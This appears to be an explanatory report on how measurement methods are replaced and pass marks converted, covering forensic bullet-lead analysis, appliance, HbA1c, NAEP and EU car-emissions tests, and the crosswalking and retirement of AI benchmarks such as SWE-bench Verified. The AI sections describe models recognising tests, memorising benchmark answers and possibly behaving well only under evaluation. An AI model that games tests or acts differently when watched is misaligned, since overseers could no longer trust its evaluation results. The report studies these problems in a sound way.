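In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's report, *Forensic Analysis* (2004), found that the FBI's instrument was the best available and its choice of elements was appropriate, but that its statistics were weaker. The FBI's written procedure grouped bullets by "chaining". Suppose, with invented numbers, that three bullets contain 0.70%, 0.73% and 0.76% antimony, and that a difference of up to 0.04 percentage points counts as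 a match. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, so all three go into one group, although the first and third don't match each other. FBI staff told the reviewers that they no longer used chaining, but the procedure they used instead was not written down.

The worst problem was that examiners couldn't tell how much a match meant. One uniform volume of molten lead could produce from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of 50. A single box could also contain bullets of as many as 14 different compositions. Nobody had data on where the boxes went, so an examiner couldn't estimate how many other people in a town owned matching bullets. The FBI claimed that its comparison would falsely match two different bullets only once in 2,500 times, but even a perfect comparison wouldn't have provided that estimate.

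The National Research Council did not recommend abandoning compositional bullet lead analysis. It thought examiners could testify that a match made a common source of lead more likely, as long as they explained how many bullets that source might have produced and never mentioned boxes of ammunition. The FBI suspended the test, revised the procedure and validated it again, but permanently discontinued the test on 1 September 2005. LeBeau, a scientist at the FBI Laboratory, lists the reasons in *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* (2013): conflicts among the recommended statistical techniques, the lack of data on where bullets were sold, and press coverage that called the test "junk science".

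### What happened to the convictions

The FBI (2007) says it examined bullet lead in about 2,500 cases between the early 1980s and 2004, and that prosecutors used the results at trial in fewer than 20% of them. When it dropped the test, it wrote to about 300 laboratories and agencies that had received reports of a match, and to national associations of prosecutors and defence lawyers. It asked the recipients to forward the letter to any prosecutor with an affected case. Sniffen (2005) reported in *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* that the FBI had not determined that the results were wrong and left the recipients to decide what to do.

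*FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005) reported that an appeal court in New Jersey had already reversed a murder conviction after rejecting the test, and that hundreds of other cases might follow. But the letters worked poorly. Two years later, *The Washington Post* and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* investigated with the help of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Their work cast doubt on at least 250 cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Criminal Convictions in Question After FBI Bullet Evidence Discredited*.

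The FBI acknowledged that its message might not have been clear enough or reached the right people. It sent a second round of letters and asked prosecutors for transcripts of its examiners' testimony. Over the next four years, reviewers went through more than 2,200 case files to identify testimony. They classed testimony as inappropriate if the examiner had tied a bullet to a single box, otherwise overstated the match, or failed to tell the jury that many unrelated bullets would match too. They evaluated 232 transcripts and found inappropriate testimony in 150 of them (65%).

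The FBI still maintained that its laboratory reports were not in error. That is defensible as far as the chemistry goes, since two bullets described as indistinguishable may well have been. But it does little to help a defendant whose jury heard that the bullet came from his box.

Letting old results stand, often called grandfathering, worked for Test Guideline 401 because a careful study from 1995 was as informative after the guideline was deleted as before. A similar rule for bullet lead would have protected testimony given before September 2005, when the FBI stopped using the method. But a claim that a bullet came from a particular box had no more support in 1985 than in 2005. Rejecting an old poisoning study would also have meant killing more animals to learn much the same thing, whereas leaving an unsound conviction alone could keep an innocent person in prison.

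A court that reopens a case may still uphold the conviction, because other evidence may be enough to support it. An examiner's exaggeration doesn't make the defendant innocent, so the court should consider in each case whether the jury might have decided differently without the claim. Courts also have an interest in treating verdicts as final, and the legal grounds for a challenge can matter as much as the science. In *Maryland v. Kulbicki* (2015), the US Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had thrown out a 1995 murder conviction involving bullet-lead evidence. The lower court had faulted the defence lawyers for not challenging the test, but the Supreme Court held that they could not have been expected to foresee in 1995 that it would be discredited.

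## How can a method change without moving the pass mark?

When a better method replaces a sound one, the old results can usually stand, but the pass mark may need to change because it was set for the old method's readings. If a maximum limit stays at the same number, a new method that reads higher makes the standard stricter, and one that reads lower makes it looser, even though nobody decided to change how strict it is. A crosswalk is a rule that converts results or pass marks from the old method to the new one, so that roughly the same products pass as before.

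### Retesting the products that barely pass

American appliance law requires a crosswalk. The Department of Energy (DOE) must review its energy tests at least every seven years. Under the U.S. Code's *Test procedures*, it must determine whether an amended test would change the measured energy use of any product. If so, it must amend the energy limit in the same rulemaking. DOE uses the amended test to measure a representative sample of products that only just meet the existing limit, and their average measured energy use becomes the new limit.

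Suppose that a type of refrigerator may use at most 500 units of energy a year, and that DOE amends the test to include opening the door. It retests five models that are exactly at the limit, with these invented results:

| Model | Old test | Amended test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 530 |
| B | 500 | 540 |
| C | 500 | 550 |
| D | 500 | 560 |
| E | 500 | 620 |
| **Average** | **500** | **560** |

If DOE left the limit at 500, all five models would become illegal. With the new limit of 560, four pass and only E fails, because it loses a lot of cold air whenever somebody opens it. Basing the limit on the average keeps it equally strict for the group but not for each model. A sixth refrigerator that used 510 units in the old test and 545 in the amended one would go from illegal to legal.

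The law treats existing models that met the old limit, such as E, as meeting the new one. This protection also covers later revisions with the same energy use, and it has no expiry date. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling E at 620 while a competitor's new model at 570 would be illegal.

The result also depends on which models DOE tests. Without E, the average would be 545, so one unusual refrigerator gives every manufacturer another 15 units. The law doesn't specify how many models DOE must test or whether popular ones should count for more. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to want their worst performers included.

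Despite these weaknesses, the rule prevents DOE from making limits stricter by changing the test. DOE can still set stricter limits, but it has to justify them openly, through a separate process that considers cost and technical feasibility.

### A blood test with two scales

The appliance rule converts the pass mark. Medical laboratories faced a similar problem with HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, and chose to convert the results as well. The test measures how much of a patient's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, has glucose attached in a particular way. Red blood cells live for about three months, so the result reflects the patient's glucose over weeks instead of at one moment.

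Doctors' treatment targets are based largely on two long trials, one American and one British, that related HbA1c to the risk of complications. NGSP, an American standardisation programme, works to align laboratories' results with those from the trials. But the older methods also detected some substances other than HbA1c. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) developed more specific reference methods and calibrated them with purified haemoglobin. According to NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*, the IFCC results were consistently 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

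The new methods were better chemistry, but switching to them without a crosswalk could have harmed patients. Someone at 7% on the old scale, a common treatment target, would have received a result of about 5.3%, and a doctor might have reduced their treatment. A clinic that kept 7% as its target on the new scale would have allowed patients to reach 8.6% on the old one.

The IFCC's answer in 2007 was to change the units. Laboratories using its scale report millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), which gives numbers such as 48 that nobody is likely to mistake for a percentage. ADEA (2009), the Australian association of diabetes educators, gave avoiding this confusion as the reason for the change. An equation connects the two scales:

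NGSP % = 0.09148 × IFCC mmol/mol + 2.152

Doctors can diagnose diabetes at 48 mmol/mol. On the older scale, this is 48 × 0.09148 + 2.152 = 6.543, which rounds to the older diagnostic threshold of 6.5%. The change of scale therefore kept the threshold equivalent.

The added constant means proportions don't carry over. A patient who goes from 96 to 48 mmol/mol has halved their result on the IFCC scale, but on the NGSP scale it has fallen only 40%, from 10.9% to 6.5%. Rounding can also move a result across the diagnostic threshold. A result of 47 mmol/mol is below the threshold, but it converts to 6.45%, which a laboratory would round to 6.5%. The Australian Diabetes Society's *HbA1c conversion table* lists 46 mmol/mol as 6.4% and 48 as 6.5%, with no entry for 47.

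Japan corrected its HbA1c scale without changing the units. Its results were about 0.4 percentage points below those used in most other countries, so the Japan Diabetes Society decided to add 0.4. Nankodo's *HbA1cの国際標準化に伴う表記法の変更*, a medical publisher's notice about the change, describes a staged introduction. From July 2010, researchers used the new values in English-language papers, while many Japanese publications gave both. Clinics kept the old values until a separate announcement. This conversion is easier to do in one's head, but an unlabelled "6.3%" from those years could be on either scale.

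An equation between reference methods is useful only if ordinary laboratories' instruments agree with those methods. NGSP therefore certifies manufacturers' methods for a year at a time. The manufacturer and a laboratory in NGSP's reference network analyse the same 40 blood samples. Since 2019, at least 36 of the manufacturer's results have had to be within 5% of the reference laboratory's. For a patient at 6.5%, that means a reading between about 6.2% and 6.8%. Before standardisation, results for the same sample varied by 4% to 8.1% in either direction, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Hemoglobin A1c testing and diabetes management*.

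The remaining differences matter near the threshold. A method that read 4% high on every sample would pass the certification test and report 6.5% for a patient whose true value was 6.25%. NGSP also keeps monitoring the equation, since either network's results could drift.

### The reading scores that fell too fast

A laboratory can run two methods on the same blood sample, but taking a reading test can affect how a pupil does on the next one. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils, instead tests new samples of children and compares the averages. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the averages for 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to fall substantially between 1984 and 1986, while the average for 13-year-olds rose slightly.

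Children learn to read over many years, so such a large fall in two years was hard to believe, especially since the age group in between had improved. Officials held back the results for at least four months while they investigated. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that these were apparently the first abnormal results in the survey's 18 years.

The survey's organisers had also changed its design. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and coverage of four subjects. Many of the reading questions were old ones, which should have made the two years comparable. But pupils saw them in different booklets, in a different order and next to questions on other subjects.

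A panel of experts concluded that the changes in design and administration had caused the fall, possibly by making the test harder for weaker pupils. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). The 1986 results couldn't settle the dispute, because the pupils and the test had changed together. NAEP published them in 1988 without comparing them with earlier years.

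Education Week (1990) reported that officials used the 1988 survey to check whether the 1986 results were genuine. NAEP randomly assigned pupils to take either the 1984 or the 1986 version of the test. The two groups should therefore have read equally well on average, and any difference beyond chance would come from the test. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the experiment and traced much of the apparent fall to the changes in the test. With the older procedures, 17-year-olds averaged 289 in 1984 and 290 in 1988, so a real collapse in 1986 would have had to disappear completely within two years.

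An invented example shows how to use such an experiment to correct a trend. The average is 250 on the old test in year 1 and 240 on the new test in year 3, an apparent fall of 10 points. In year 5, a random half of the sample takes the old test and averages 251, while the other half takes the new test and averages 243. The new test therefore produces scores 8 points lower. Adding 8 to the year 3 average gives 248, so the real fall was about 2 points.

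Even those 2 points might be due to chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 and each half contains 2,000 pupils, the measured 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the new test had the same effect in year 3 as in year 5.

Running both versions takes more work, but planning the comparison before the change takes much less work than reconstructing it afterwards. NAEP now keeps a long-term trend test that it seldom changes, separate from its main test, which it can modernise. When it revised the trend test in 2004, it gave the old and new versions to comparable groups in the same year.

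### Car makers and the inflated baseline

Unlike the pupils in the NAEP experiment, who gained nothing by doing worse on one version, European car makers stood to gain from the results of a changeover. The EU sets a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, adjusted for each manufacturer according to the weight of its cars. For 2020 the target was 95 grams per kilometre (g/km), measured by NEDC, a laboratory test from the 1970s. By 2017, cars on the road emitted almost 40% more than their official figures.

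A longer and more demanding test, WLTP, began to replace NEDC in 2017. It usually gave higher readings, so leaving the target at 95 would have tightened it. The EU wanted "comparable stringency", as the Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP* explains, and converted each manufacturer's target by the ratio between the two tests for its own cars. Apart from adjustments for weight, the rule was:

new target = old target × (average WLTP result in 2020 ÷ average NEDC result in 2020)

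In 2020 the EU still judged manufacturers by NEDC. A high WLTP figure that year therefore could not put a manufacturer over its target, but it raised the target for later years. Manufacturers also declared their own official WLTP figures. They couldn't declare less than the test had measured, but the rules set no maximum. The Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* described this as a loophole.

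By 2018 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had examined 114 sets of data and found that declared WLTP values averaged 4.5% above measured ones, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. Some were 13% above, according to Auto Express' *Car makers may already be manipulating new emissions tests*. Under NEDC, declared values had typically been about 4% below measured ones.

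The measured values were suspect too. *Documents reveal*, by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, describes Commission documents about cars tested with depleted batteries, altered gear changes and the start-stop system switched off, all of which increase fuel use. In the group's example, such settings raise a true figure of 100 g/km to 105, and declaring a value higher than the measured one raises it to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives 93.5, only 6.5% below the true figure.

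Manufacturers denied any trickery. They also had an innocent reason to declare slightly more than they measured, because a margin reduces the risk that production cars will fail later checks. The change from understating to overstating fits the incentive, but WLTP's ban on declaring less than the measured value would also have raised the declared figures.

The EU didn't have to prove a motive to remove much of the advantage. It required manufacturers to report the measured WLTP values of their 2020 cars and based the targets from 2025 onwards on those. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, used data on 11.4 million cars and found that declared values were on average 4.8% too high. Applying their average ratios to the old target shows the size of the correction:

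| | Using declared values | Using measured values |
|---|---|---|
| WLTP result ÷ NEDC result | 1.211 | 1.157 |
| Old target of 95 g/km converted to WLTP | 115.0 | 109.9 |
| After the 15% cut for 2025 | 97.8 | 93.4 |
| After the 55% cut for 2030 | 51.8 | 49.5 |

The official results differ slightly because the Commission's researchers weighted each manufacturer by its 2021 sales. They calculated a baseline of 110.1 g/km and targets of 93.6 for 2025 and 49.5 for 2030.

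The fix was only partial. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still depended on declared values, so manufacturers that had overstated their emissions had looser targets for four years. Using measured values also doesn't help if someone sets up the car to burn more fuel during the measurement.

Converting each manufacturer's target separately also raised a question of fairness. In the measured data, the ratio was about 1.20 for the companies that make up Stellantis and 1.12 for BMW's group. Before adjusting for weight, a target of 95 would become 114 for Stellantis but 106 for BMW. A company whose cars had been especially well tuned to the old test would carry that advantage into the new one. From 2025, manufacturers share a common baseline, again adjusted for weight.

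That baseline may remain important for years. In 2026 a document from the Council of the European Union still used 110.1 g/km as the reference point in discussing a proposal to cut emissions from new cars by 90% in 2035 instead of 100%. A 90% cut would leave a target of 11 g/km. Any remaining error in the baseline would change that target by the same percentage, whereas a target of zero would not depend on the baseline.

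### Linking AI benchmarks

Developers replace AI benchmarks much more often than regulators replace car tests, and few AI systems take all of them. The research group Epoch AI has built a statistical crosswalk, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places systems and benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the curve that predicts a system's score:

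expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes a capability increase of about 35 points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

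Systems that have taken more than one benchmark provide the link. In the following invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the old one has a difficulty of 130:

| System | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| Y | 50% | not tested | 130 |
| Z | not tested | 50% | 150 |

X scores 73% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 10 points below the new benchmark's difficulty, which must be 150. Z is then 20 points more capable than Y, although they never took the same benchmark. A pass mark of 73% on the old benchmark becomes 27% on the new one.

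Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that used 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch AI fixes it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

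A link is weak if it depends on a few unusual systems. Suppose X had memorised some of the old benchmark's answers and scored 88% instead of 73%. The new benchmark would then seem 30 points harder instead of 20, and a pass mark of 73% would convert to 12% instead of 27%. If the rule required a minimum score, this contamination would make the new benchmark too easy to pass.

Good links also require systems with middling scores on both benchmarks, because a system that scores almost 100% could be slightly or vastly more capable than the benchmark requires. With a slope of 0.1, scores between 10% and 90% cover a range of about 44 points of capability. If the new benchmark is more than 44 points harder than the old one, no system can score in that range on both, and the link has to go through a third benchmark of intermediate difficulty. This is likely when developers replace a benchmark only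 after it is saturated. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few systems do well on them.

A large amount of data doesn't guarantee a good link between two versions of the index. Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. But *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, reports that too few results connect the internal data with Epoch AI's for scores on the two versions to be directly comparable.

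Revised benchmarks can cause the same problem as NAEP's rearranged questions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a sensible rule to detect this in a published collection of benchmark results. If more than half of the systems' scores change between two snapshots, and the median change is at least one percentage point, the paper treats the benchmark as a new one. It then links that benchmark to the others through the statistical model instead of assuming that a benchmark with the same name is still the same test.

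A regulator couldn't simply write an index score into a rule. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so a system's score can shift even when its own results haven't changed, and the two fixed points may change too, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A legal pass mark would need a dated version of the index with frozen values for each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The regulator would then have to decide when to update that version, as NGSP does when it monitors the HbA1c equation.

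### When no formula will work

Even a crosswalk that matches the averages perfectly can change who passes if the new method is more precise. The factory in the method-shopping example emitted 52 units against a limit of 50 and passed 31% of the time, because the measurements had a standard deviation of 4. If a new method reduces that to 1, the factory will pass 2% of the time. A cleaner factory emitting 48 units will pass 98% of the time instead of 69%. A more precise method should have this effect, but a company that has been passing by luck will experience it as a stricter limit.

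The more serious failure occurs when the two methods measure different things. In the oil-and-grease example, a litre of a factory's waste water gave 16 milligrams with the old solvent and 14 with the new one, which dissolves only half the wax. Waste from a second factory, with 2 milligrams of oil and 14 of wax, would also give 16 with the old solvent but 9 with the new one. An old limit of 16 would have to become 14 for the first factory and 9 for the second. If the regulator chose the average, 11.5, the first factory would fail with the same waste as before, and the second could pollute more and still pass.

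A regulator can check for this problem by calculating the conversion formula separately for different kinds of product. If the formulas agree, one will probably work for all of them. A single formula doesn't work for individual European car models, because the ratio of WLTP to NEDC results ranges from about 0.8 to 1.4. A car at 95 g/km by NEDC could be anywhere from 76 to 133 g/km by WLTP, so the average ratio is useful for a large fleet but not for a single car. The HbA1c equation works for most patients, but NGSP warns that some haemoglobin variants and conditions that shorten the life of red blood cells can distort results.

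For AI benchmarks, the crosswalk depends on the assumption that one underlying ability determines all the scores. Ho and his co-authors say this isn't true, but it is often a good approximation. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, although the lowest was 0.46. These correlations arise partly because each benchmark contributes to the index. Using a different method, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the six scores on one well-known leaderboard contained only about as much information as two independent scores.

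Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two reasons why scores could move together. The reason could be "deep", meaning that a single ability improves performance on everything, or "contingent", meaning that the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. A crosswalk based on past systems would work in either case until a developer started to specialise, when it could fail badly if the reason was contingent.

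Specialisation is already visible in Claude models. Ho and colleagues found that they did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. In a separate analysis of benchmark scores, Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern besides general capability. Claude models were at one end of it, strong at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics. If a regulator replaced a coding benchmark with a visual one and converted the pass mark through the general index, the new test would be harder for these models for reasons unrelated to the original requirement.

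The danger is greater for a rule on a specific harmful capability, such as breaking into computers. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber version, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. A regulator who wanted to replace one cybersecurity benchmark with another should link them through systems tested on both, including some that specialised in cybersecurity. If specialised and general systems needed different conversions between the two scores, the regulator would have to decide again which attacks a system must not be able to carry out, and set a new pass mark on that basis.

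## How are AI benchmarks retired and replaced?

Epoch AI's index can link an old AI benchmark to a new one, but someone must first decide that the old one is no longer good enough. This decision comes up often. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that the best systems' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A chemical test takes three to eight years to become an OECD guideline, so a benchmark that went through the same process could be out of date before it was adopted.

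### Why benchmarks wear out

Saturation has no close counterpart in water testing. A cadmium test is still useful when every town passes it, and a benchmark that sets a minimum, such as refusing to help with obvious crimes, could be too. Saturation matters when people want to rank systems or show that a system can't do something dangerous, because a score near the top doesn't indicate how far the system's ability extends beyond the test. A chemist can dilute a sample that is too concentrated for the instrument, but AI evaluation has no equivalent step.

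Benchmark contamination has only a weak counterpart in water testing. Laboratory staff may recognise a proficiency sample, but last year's test has no effect on the water. An AI system can learn from any benchmark material in its training data, and developers collect much of that data from the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmarks.

AI developers can tune their models to a benchmark, much as some European carmakers tuned their cars especially well to the old emissions test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 4, which Meta tuned specifically for benchmarks based on conversation.

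Faulty benchmark questions resemble the errors in the animal tests that toxicologists use as a reference. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 6.49% of all questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and in 57% of the virology questions analysed. These errors make little difference when the best systems score 50%, but at 90% they could account for almost two-thirds of the remaining wrong answers.

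AI systems can also recognise a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example in which the model GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". That was harmless, but a system that behaved well only when it expected a test could pass a safety evaluation and then cause harm in use. In a similar case, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could look for it. An AI system might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and there would be no separate piece of code to find.

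Benchmarks also have the maintenance problems that affect laboratory methods. Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked the answers in DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. By September 2026 that model was no longer available, so Anthropic used one of its own models instead, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Changing the marking model can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, but it doesn't change the ranking of systems.

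### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven grounds for deprecating a benchmark, which means telling people to stop using it for current and future systems:

- saturation;
- contamination;
- statistical bias, as when a system scores well at spotting rare faults by calling everything normal;
- a high rate of errors in the questions or answers;
- an obsolete task, such as making words from jumbled letters;
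- assumptions that no longer hold, as when a benchmark asks for one fact from a long document but real users need several facts combined;
- changes over time in what the task or its labels mean.

The list sets no thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues want it to work like case law, building up precedents over time. This suits a young field, but it leaves more room for argument than the fixed limits that decide whether a bank's trading desk can keep using its model.

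Partial deprecation means removing or repairing the faulty part of a benchmark and publishing the result as a new version. This often works when questions have leaked or a modest number of answers are wrong. A benchmark whose task is obsolete usually has to be fully deprecated, because correcting its answers would not make the task relevant again.

Developers already deprecate parts of benchmarks informally. For its September system card, Anthropic had experts correct the wording of 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark. It also left out 34 of the 200 tasks in a programming benchmark because the original programs did badly on their own tests. These changes probably improved the benchmarks, but when a company changes the benchmarks it uses to test its own models, others can't easily compare their results with its results.

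Under the proposed framework, a benchmark's creators would normally retire it. If they refused or had run out of money, a government agency, industry consortium or public-interest group could do so. In an urgent case, an agency could list a benchmark as deprecated before hearing the creators' appeal. By contrast, EPA gives an air-monitor manufacturer at least 60 days to respond before it cancels a designation.

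The deprecation notice would name the affected version, give the reasons and timetable, suggest a replacement and explain how to treat old results. It would also explain how to appeal, and allow researchers and legal investigators to keep using the old version. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional notice for the original version of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. The notice is issued in May 2025, takes effect in November and recommends switching to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months after the fictional notice would have taken effect.

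A procedure for retiring benchmarks is little use if nobody wants to start it. An AI developer gains from a flawed benchmark that makes its systems look good, and retiring the benchmark would undermine the developer's earlier claims. Benchmark creators also have reputations to protect. The paper proposes discouraging the use of deprecated benchmarks as a condition of compliance, even to the point of blocking access to systems tested on them. That seems too harsh, since an old score does little harm if the developer labels it clearly and reports better evidence beside it. It would be enough to stop counting the old score as evidence.

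### What creators disclose

Readers often lack the information to judge whether a benchmark is still sound. BetterBench, a 2024 paper by a team led by Anka Reuel of Stanford University, checked 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality. Most of the benchmarks did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, and outsiders could not easily reproduce the results.

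*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger survey, found similar gaps in about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the survey looked for, and 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Such comparisons are rare in AI, although accredited laboratories make them routinely.

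Evaluation Cards present the available information about a benchmark and its results in a standard form. They trace each score to a specific benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so readers don't confuse versions with similar names. The framework also covers maintenance and later use. On the public site, a developer can state whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. This entry is voluntary, and the site shows no status if the developer leaves it out.

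The status shows that a benchmark has been retired, but not what would cause its retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues go further and ask creators to plan for retirement from the start, although the minimum they suggest is a plan for archiving the data and code. A more useful plan would include a trigger, such as requiring a new audit once any system scores 80%. Creators could agree on a trigger more easily at the start, before they knew which companies it would benefit.

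### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and tests whether an AI system can fix faults in real software. It uses fault reports from 12 public projects, along with the programmers' own fixes. The system sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, then changes the code. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

Many of the SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. It published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI linked this work to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Developers soon routinely reported Verified scores when they released new systems.

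On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the systems' fault or the benchmark's. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one:

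| Finding | Tasks | Share of those audited |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests checked functions that the description didn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| **Total faulty** | **82** | **59.4%** |

In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the task description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function another name would have failed.

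The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, so a system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for a later system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that score, it failed 25 tasks, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It could have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests checked for, or OpenAI's engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks faulty.

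OpenAI had direct evidence that models had memorized some answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand.

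This showed that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that exposure had raised their scores. The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled a later software release that introduced the feature the tests required. But *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up after the company filtered out tasks it might have memorised.

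### A replacement with the same fault

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as an interim replacement after checking it for contamination and finding fewer and milder cases. It audited the tasks themselves only after the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's retraction to 8 July, four and a half months after the recommendation.

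The new benchmark, like the old one, took its tasks from software projects' records. Programmers write tests to check their own fix, so the tests often reject other correct fixes. An audit before the recommendation would probably have exposed this problem. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant reports a full audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The participant told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

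OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it trailed a rival on the benchmark it gave up. In R&D World's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and Claude Fable 5 scores 80.0%. The outside audit supports OpenAI's main finding, but developers can gain from retiring a benchmark as well as from keeping one.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI named no new replacement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI systems, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The firm's switch to the DeepSWE benchmark raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in its index, moving it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

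DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, but Anthropic complains that the benchmark's hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions by Claude Fable 5.1. Although Anthropic is not neutral about its own model's failures, its complaint closely resembles OpenAI's findings about the two older benchmarks.

Other developers followed OpenAI slowly and only in part. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reported results on the recommended replacement in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) still gave a Verified score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July. By September, Anthropic had left Verified out of its main results but still reported 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, almost two months after OpenAI's retraction. Google DeepMind's results table for its Gemini 4 models includes neither benchmark.

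OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, but it could only stop using the benchmark and advise others to stop. No organization withdrew it the way the OECD deleted its lethal-dose test. For months, readers could find new scores on the benchmark from one leading company and a warning against using it from another.

### Benchmarks with a planned successor

Computer makers have a more orderly way of replacing benchmarks. SPEC, a consortium founded in 1988, publishes collections of programs that measure how fast processors work. When it released a new collection in 2006, it set a timetable for retiring the previous one. After three months, a company that submitted a result from the old collection also had to submit one from the new. After six months, SPEC stopped publishing results from the old collection. Companies could still use it, but they had to disclose that it had been retired.

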